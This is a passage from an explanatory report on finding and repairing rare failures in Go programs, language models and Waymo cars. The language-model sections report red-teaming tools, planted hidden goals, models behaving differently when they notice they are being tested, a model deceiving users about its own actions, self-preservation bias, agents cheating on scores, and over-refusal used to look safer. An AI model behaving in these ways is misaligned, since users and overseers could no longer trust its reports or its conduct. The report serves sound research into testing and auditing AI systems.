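The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took only the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The team added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost every game. However, the rule also blocks passing in some positions where any move loses stones and passing is correct, and another attacker learned to steer the repaired program into them.

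The team trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and this attacker discovered the cyclic attack. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, which the team estimated was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A later estimate of the computation used for KataGo lowers the share to 10%. The attacker also worked without the passing rule, winning 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

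Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

### Three repairs and the attackers that followed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

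| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker from the same series | a few per cent at most | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, attacker with a separate history | as above | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
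| Different network architecture | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last column includes the computation used to train the earlier attackers that each new one was built on. Someone who already has an earlier attacker needs far less. The final step in attacking the May 2024 version of KataGo took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the defender's total. However, most of the defender's computation went into learning to play Go. The nine-round defender used about 28,300 GPU-days, of which only about 6,600 were for the repair, including training the attackers it practiced against. The attacker's 1,401 GPU-days were 5% of the defender's total but about 21% of the computation used for the repair.

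#### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, made the first of these repairs. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. He chose the positions by hand and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties.

By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's training continued, but by December a new attacker from Tseng and colleagues won 65%. Wu added positions from that attacker to the training in February 2024, and by May its win rate had fallen to 3%. The next attacker made a larger, oblong loop and won 75%. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December network at 4,096 visits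 on his third attempt. The tests did not include the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024.

The search also found a different kind of failure. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo looked further ahead. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the repair for cyclic groups probably did not cause this weakness.

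#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Tseng's team also automated the whole exchange. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. The team then trained the attacker against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender beat all eight attackers it had met since the first round, but a ninth attacker won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits.

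The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against defenders using as few as 16 visits, so a developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have thought the repair had worked. But the ninth attacker beat those defenders too, including at high visit counts. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies.

The team trained two more attackers without using the intermediate defenders. One leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture while a long loop forms. The defender could save the loop by capturing one of those stones, but it connects its own stones and loses the whole group. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The other attacker won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The repair therefore gave some protection when the defender looked far enough ahead.

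The repair made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the unrepaired version won 66% of games against the repaired one, though both were still far stronger than any human.

#### A different architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points first and from distant ones only over many layers. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. It reached top professional level and won two of three games against professionals.

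The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer, compared with 97% against KataGo. But it had trained only against KataGo, and it also did poorly against two other convolutional programs, Leela Zero (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo (3.5%), so the low figure may just reflect an unfamiliar opponent. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. That additional training used 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The team also cites ResTNet, a hybrid of the two architectures, which resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some.

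### Why the repairs did not generalise

The networks may have learned the examples instead of a rule for judging loops. All nine attackers in the repeated rounds used cyclic groups, but the loop's size, its position and the stones inside it varied. These differences hardly matter to a person who knows how to defend against one such attack. Yet in most rounds, the next variation beat the defender, at least when the defender used little look-ahead.

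The repairs generalised somewhat. Over the first four rounds, the defenders steadily improved against an attacker they had never met, one trained to beat KataGo's December 2023 network, but then they stopped improving against it. The repairs seem to have fixed more failures than the examples they were trained on, but not all of them. More games of the same sort would probably not have helped much, because nearly a fifth of the defender's games were already against attackers, and those games showed it only a handful of strategies.

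Wu proposed more specifically that information travels around the loop and the network cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times. A group with two liberties, each counted four times, would look as safe as one with eight.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside KataGo. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, with the loop closed in one and broken in the other. The change made little or no difference to the game, but a few of the network's internal signals differed sharply, especially in layer 26. Training on attack positions changed the same signals. This is good evidence that the network treats closed loops differently, but not that it counts liberties twice. KataGo also receives liberty counts from ordinary code, so any double counting would have to happen later, presumably when the network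 judges whether a group will survive.

The transformer made a similar mistake. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits, although Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the loop reduced the estimate to 1.7%. Convolution alone therefore probably isn't the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

Tseng's team suspects that self-play causes the weakness. If both players misjudge loops in the same way, neither learns to attack them, so the network gets little correction. The transformer's weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the transformer became stronger, which fits this explanation. But all the programs in the experiments learned mainly by self-play, so the team could not compare them with a strong program trained another way. Self-play also explains how the weakness arose better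 than why it survived, because in the repeated rounds the defenders played many games against opponents that did attack loops.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an Alignment Forum summary of the experiments, suggested that some of the attacks do their damage too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Wang's team found some evidence for this when they examined ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. Against deeper search, the attacker's successful traps also took longer to close, an average of 8.4 moves instead of 6.4. But in five positions from games lost at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after 1 billion. Searching further ahead reduces the failures, but no practical amount of search eliminates them.

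I think the most convincing explanation for the failed repairs is that the training examples lacked variety. This explains both why the network partly improved and why new loops still beat it. Wu's theory could also be true, since a network that counts liberties wrongly might learn many exceptions without learning to count them correctly.

### What a cheap failure test made possible

The original cyclic attacker trained on about a million games, which the rules of Go judged automatically. A person taking 30 seconds to judge each game would have needed some 8,400 hours. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

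Finding the attacks still took a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the defenders. Easy judging also did not produce much variety in the attacks. The attacker was rewarded for winning, so once it had a strategy that worked, training did little to push it toward another. Redwood's contractors had repeated their successful tricks for much the same reason.

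Starting an attacker's training from a different point can help it find a new kind of attack, but not reliably. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers from the same early network, which did not yet use loops. One discovered the gift attack, while the other found another cyclic attack. They suggest developing attack methods that need less compute, so that a defender can train against many more strategies, or training Go programs against a varied population of opponents.

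### How far the result applies outside Go

Tseng's team argues that it should be easy to build a reliable system for Go. The rules are exact, an attacker has few legal moves, and playing safely does not conflict with playing well. If repairs fail in Go, they may well fail in less orderly settings.

But Go gives the attacker unusual advantages. The attacker can practise for as long as it likes against an exact copy of a program that never changes, and it influences the game for hundreds of moves. A company, by contrast, can limit access to its system and update it when an attack appears. The experiments did not test defences that adapt during an attack.

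The attackers' win rates are also a poor guide to how often the weakness comes up in ordinary games. Cyclic groups were so rare for most players that the weakness went unnoticed for years. Board size matters too, since the cyclic attacks did not work on the smallest boards, where KataGo plays almost perfectly.

Finally, Go allows repairs that many other tasks do not. Go programs used to misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Wu solved this in KataGo by adding ordinary code that works out the result. Similar code might help with cyclic groups, but none of the three defences used it. Redwood had no exact rules for injury on which to base such code.

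## Language models searching for rare failures in other language models

Searching for new attacks in Go took little human time because the rules determined who won each game. Few language model failures can be identified by such rules, so researchers use one language model to search for inputs that cause a failure and another to judge the results.

The developer describes the unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, for example "the assistant claims to have read a document that it never opened". A model uses this description to write inputs that might lead to the behaviour. The model under test responds, and a judge model scores the response against the description. The scores guide the choice of further inputs. People still have to write the description and look at the worst results, but they don't have to write or judge every attempt.

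### Training a model to write the inputs

Redwood tried to train a language model to invent new failures, but the texts it produced were very similar to one another. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, trained models called investigators to turn a randomly chosen target behaviour into a varied set of prompts that cause it. The investigators learn first from examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewards prompts that cause the target behaviour.

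In tests where the target model had to make a particular false claim, a language model judged 25 attempts for each description. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* also reports a 75.5% success rate for an investigator trained only on examples, on behaviours such as the speaker compulsively picking their skin. These rates measure how well the investigator can cause a behaviour, not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

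Reinforcement learning works badly for very rare behaviours because an investigator that never causes one gets no reward to learn from. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann describes a solution that uses responses proposed by a separate model to get a lower bound on how likely the target is to show the behaviour. This bound serves as a smoother reward.

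A standard inequality shows how such a bound can work. Let P(x) be the probability that the target shows the behaviour on prompt x, p(y|x) the probability that it gives the particular response y, and q(y) the probability that the other model proposes y. If all the proposed responses show the behaviour, then

ln P(x) ≥ Σ q(y) · ln [p(y|x) / q(y)], summed over the proposed responses y.

Suppose the behaviour can appear in two responses, to which the target gives probabilities of 0.6 in a million and 0.4 in a million, so its true probability is one in a million. If the other model proposes each response half the time, the bound is 0.98 in a million. A prompt that makes both responses ten times as likely raises the bound tenfold, so the investigator can learn from the change. A sample of 25 responses would almost certainly contain no failure with either prompt.

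According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce's bound covers both how often and how strongly responses match a description. Transluce used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for openly available models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Schwettmann also describes preliminary work that varies one feature of these prompts at a time to learn which features matter. This could help a developer describe the failure set from a few failing prompts.

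### Auditing many behaviours or measuring one

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for many kinds of behaviour at once. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed, that outlines a situation. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the target model over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

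Petri's first tests covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, reports that the tests revealed deception and manipulation, and that some models raised the alarm about harmless actions because of cues in the story.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger test with 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, for a total of 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best overall results of the models tested. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it.

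These scores are useful for comparing models but do not estimate a failure rate in ordinary use. They depend on how many of the seeds could cause a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Even if the seeds resembled real use, 362 conversations without a failure would rule out only rates above about 0.8%.

A target may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that prompts the auditor to revise implausible messages before the target sees them. On Claude models, the changes reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. They also made some opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a lower score can mean that the search got worse. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool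 to Meridian Labs*, reports that the accompanying version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what a developer needs when the kind of failure is already known. The tool takes a description of one behaviour, generates scenarios for it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. *Bloom* reports results on 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and a model's bias in favour of itself.

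Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* reports that Bloom's developers compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *How Bloom is transforming automated behavioral evaluations for frontier AI models*. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the people ranked the transcripts identically. Anthropic gave no such figure for the three judges in Petri 2.0.

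### How judge errors distort a small failure rate

A judge can rank transcripts well and still misestimate how often a rare failure occurs. If it scored every transcript two points higher than people did, its rank correlation with their scores would be perfect, but it would count far more transcripts as failures.

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

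m = p · s + (1 − p) · f.

The table uses a judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000.

| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged conversations that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.9% |

At a true rate of 1%, the missed failures and false alarms happen to cancel out. At 0.001%, the measured rate is about 100 times too high because almost all the flagged cases are false alarms. If a repair removed every real failure, the measured rate would hardly change.

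A developer who knows s and f can solve the equation for p:

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

But the estimate of f has to be very accurate. In the last row, a developer who believed that f was 0.09% instead of 0.1% would get a failure rate 12 times too high, and one who believed it was 0.11% would get a negative rate. Measuring f with a standard error of half the true failure rate would take about 40 million harmless conversations with reliable labels. Forty transcripts are far too few, because even if all 40 were harmless and the judge flagged none, f could still be as high as 7.5%.

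Having people check what the judge flags is much easier. In a million conversations with a true failure rate of 0.001%, the judge flags about 1,009, including nine of the ten real failures. One person can read these in a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. The developer still has to estimate how many failures the judge missed, which requires conversations already known to contain failures.

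A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and some mistakes are systematic. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports five disagreements over a judge's verdicts, including three in which the judge counted a polite request from the target as a threat. Another model might easily read those messages the same way. The experiments avoid part of this problem by using fixed rules to decide whether an action takes effect, but deciding whether a message is a threat still requires judgement.

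False alarms are an even bigger problem when the judge's scores guide the search. If false alarms are 100 times as common as real failures, a program that looks for high scores will usually find a false alarm first and may then produce many variations of it.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even with a perfect judge, a failure may never appear in the sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the rates of such failures on three small transformers. They counted it as a "failure" when the network chose a particular next token, which a program can check without a judge. To get the true rates, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs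 of the network.

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the failure is common, and then corrects for the change. Let D(x) be the real probability of input x, q(x) its probability under the altered distribution, and c(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is the average of

c(x) · D(x) / q(x)

over inputs drawn from q. Suppose the network fails only when two particular words appear, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling its place in the text. The true failure rate is one in a million. If q raises each chance to one half, a quarter of the samples fail, and each failure counts as (0.001 / 0.5)², or 4 in a million. The average is one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough for a good estimate.

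This works only if q reaches all the important failures. If a different pair of words causes nine more failures per million and q almost never produces that pair, the estimate will usually still be one in a million, which is ten times too low. Wu and Hilton tested one version that adjusts the probability of each token separately and another that can also account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on smaller networks and the second on larger ones.

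Activation extrapolation estimates how often a network fails without searching for failing inputs. It runs the network on ordinary inputs, records the internal signals just before the output, and estimates how often those signals would reach values that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the signals into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. Suppose a failure requires a total above 10, and three ordinary inputs give 6 + 1, 1 + 5 and 2 + 2. None of these totals exceeds 10, but 6 + 5 does, so one of the nine possible combinations is a failure. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent. If a high first part never occurs together with a high second part, the real network never fails and the estimate is too high.

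Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of the true probability p by the loss

p / p̂ − ln(p / p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. On this measure, importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. A simpler form of activation extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the network's scores, did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

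Activation extrapolation, the weaker method, could still be important for repair. Developers can try to make a failure rarer by training the network to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this is essentially the adversarial training that Redwood used. Activation extrapolation could in principle let developers train against a failure before finding any examples of it. Wu and Hilton suggested this but did not test it.

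Wu and Hilton also helped the methods in their comparison by first adjusting each one's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They did this because many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

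They also propose a method that divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, it could estimate a probability of one in a billion as nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, this method beat the strongest earlier method on two of three small networks and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a dangerous system is safe to release might reasonably prefer overestimates.

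None of these results covers a realistic failure of a large model. Wu and Hilton chose each token of their inputs independently, which produces odd text. They also point out that a developer could filter out a single unwanted token. More important failures usually extend over a long answer or a series of actions.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Jones and colleagues worked with full-size models. They measured the probability that each query in a test set would make the model fail, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then extrapolated from the ten highest values to a larger number of queries.

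For an elicitation probability p, they define the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest scores, the value that one query in n exceeds follows

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b come from fitting a line to the ten highest scores. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. Among 100,000 queries, the exponent would be about 1.8, so the worst query would fail about once in 60 attempts.

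Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale, and its predictions were too low 72% of the time.

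They also predicted the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even when each query is unlikely to fail. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. With 1,000 test queries, the average error in this prediction was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. It also assumes that the test set is large enough to show how the highest values grow. If a failure depends on something missing from the test set, such as a rare language, the ten highest values may not reveal it. But unlike an estimate of the failure rate alone, the method identifies the tested queries most likely to fail, and a repair can start from those.

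### Planted behaviours show how much a search misses

A search that has found ten kinds of failure may have found all of them or only a small share. To measure this share, researchers train a particular behaviour into a model and test whether someone unaware of the behaviour can find it.

Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had teams of human researchers investigate it. It later gave the same task to an agent, a language model that could chat with the target, analyse data and inspect the target's internal signals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

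This gain is smaller than it may seem, because just four independent attempts would succeed at least once 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the agents tended to get stuck on the same wrong ideas, or the step that combined their findings sometimes rejected the correct finding.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses a set of models in which researchers planted different hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It did best with tools that need no access to the model's internal signals, such as one that collects the model's responses to many different prompts written by another model. Its success also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

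Planted behaviours vary in how hard they are to find, which makes it hard to apply the results to natural failures. For example, if a search finds 42% of planted behaviours and ten natural kinds of failure, a developer can estimate that there are about 24 natural kinds in total only by assuming that natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones.

A search is easier when the developer already knows what to look for. Rubinlake reports that in tests of Bloom, researchers instructed models to show ten different quirks, and Bloom distinguished nine of these models from an ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Anthropic published another test in January 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Instructed quirks and open sabotage are both poor substitutes for a rare failure. A better test for the problem in this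 report would be to plant a known behaviour that appears on only one input in a million and measure how often a search finds it.

### Language models that repair other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also automated the repair. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and seeing how each one scored. Each method could train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

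The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after repair − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. Chen and colleagues averaged the improvements across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method with improvements of 50%, 50% and 0% scores zero, although their ordinary average is 33%.

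Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that the agents never saw to test whether the repairs generalised. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also improved the score on the hidden one. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so their later tests with Petri are stronger evidence for the chosen methods than the hidden benchmark is. In new conversations of one, three and five turns, the repaired models did better on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

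The repairs reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the Petri score for following hidden instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

Using several benchmarks was important. When agents worked on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it, but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same failure. The negative figure means that the method made the model worse on that benchmark.

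#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human participants had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also makes the agents' result look somewhat better than it is.

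The comparison is more useful as evidence about cost than about skill. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. A fairer test of skill would let the researchers run and revise their methods too.

#### Side effects and cheating

To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested each repaired model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. Instruction following got worse in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. All ten repairs still passed, because the samples were so small that the check could reliably reject only repairs that lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points. The repair for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, also lowered the mathematics score by 10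 points.

Refusing more requests is an easy way to make a model look safer. In a separate experiment, agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused more harmless requests than the original. This rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The best rejected version scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one.

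A monitor and a second check found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the final methods came from these attempts, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about honest mistakes. They argue that automated research can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, which would make developers confident in a repair that doesn't work. Hidden benchmarks reduce this risk when a failure is easy to measure, but they help less if they and the judge share a mistaken idea of what counts as a failure.

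#### Common failures and rare ones

The failures in these experiments were also common. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the original model scored below 0.9 out of 1, and the average benchmark had about 200 examples. Two hundred ordinary examples would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list rare failures as an unsolved problem and suggest either estimating very small failure rates accurately enough to train against them, or starting from a few known examples and automatically building a test that causes the failure more often.

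## Driverless cars that passed stopped school buses after a software fix

The failures that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired were common enough to appear in small benchmarks. A driverless car's known failure can depend on a scene that most drives never include. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, extended. In 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly drove past such buses. A person watching the video can usually recognise the failure at once. But the input is everything the car's sensors record over many seconds of driving, and nobody can list every possible input or prove that the car handles them all correctly.

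### From a news report to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident. NHTSA reasoned that similar ones had probably happened already, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

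Atlanta's schools counted six instances of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and by late November 2025 it had documented 19 instances.

Waymo explained the failure in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, but its software would then classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would move on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

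Earlier releases had included this feature without causing the problem. The problem began with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most cars received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software wrongly determined that cars were blocking someone. The failure was a side effect of an update to another part of the system, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it.

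Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before its next regular update, and it installed the new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus, and it also changes other behaviour around buses.

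In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña: "We will continue analyzing our vehicles' performance."

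### More violations after the update

The Austin school district soon doubted the repair. Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, but the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since that letter. Waymo was still rolling out the update until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not have it yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply, and the company refused to stop driving during those hours.

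In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo had "another two or three violations" afterward.

A short session like this can provide useful recordings but is too small a sample to show that a failure is rare. Even if the two cars approached a bus 240 times in total, there was a 79% chance that a failure that happens once in 1,000 encounters would not appear. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, so the same rate would produce several failures every week.

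On 19 December, a camera recorded a Waymo car slowing but not stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By then the district had at least 22 recordings, seven of which showed children, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. The count was 24 by mid-January. Atlanta's count had reached nine by the end of that month, Education Week (2026) reported.

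One of the January cases had a different cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus coming the other way. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

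The car did stop that morning, and it waited for an answer. The repair may have worked as Waymo intended, but a person made the mistake. Changing how the car ranks its priorities would not prevent that kind of mistake.

The release that Waymo blamed may not explain all the earlier incidents either. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before that release, so if the first incident happened in May, it must have had another cause. As with the counting network's 42 errors, a single description, "passed a stopped school bus", seems to cover several faults.

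### What NHTSA is investigating now

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The agency said it wants to find out why. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

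Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents in the filing is confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether most of them happened after the fix.

In the school districts' figures, only about a quarter of the incidents came after the remedy. Austin and Atlanta had together recorded 25 by late November 2025 and 33 by the end of January. If NHTSA had counted all 33, it would have needed at least 18 more incidents from after the remedy to reach a majority. It may know of many incidents from after January or from other cities, or it may have left out some of the early ones.

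Waymo's statement, if accurate, is fairly strong evidence that something improved. The 12 citations it reported in the recall came within about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 weeks of school between the start of April and early November 2026 would have brought about 33 more. If there were none, the rule of three puts the citation rate at less than a tenth of its earlier level, assuming that the cars met as many buses each week and that cameras and police were as likely to catch violations. But this is little evidence that the November update worked, since Waymo may have made further changes during the winter.

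#### Violations per bus encounter

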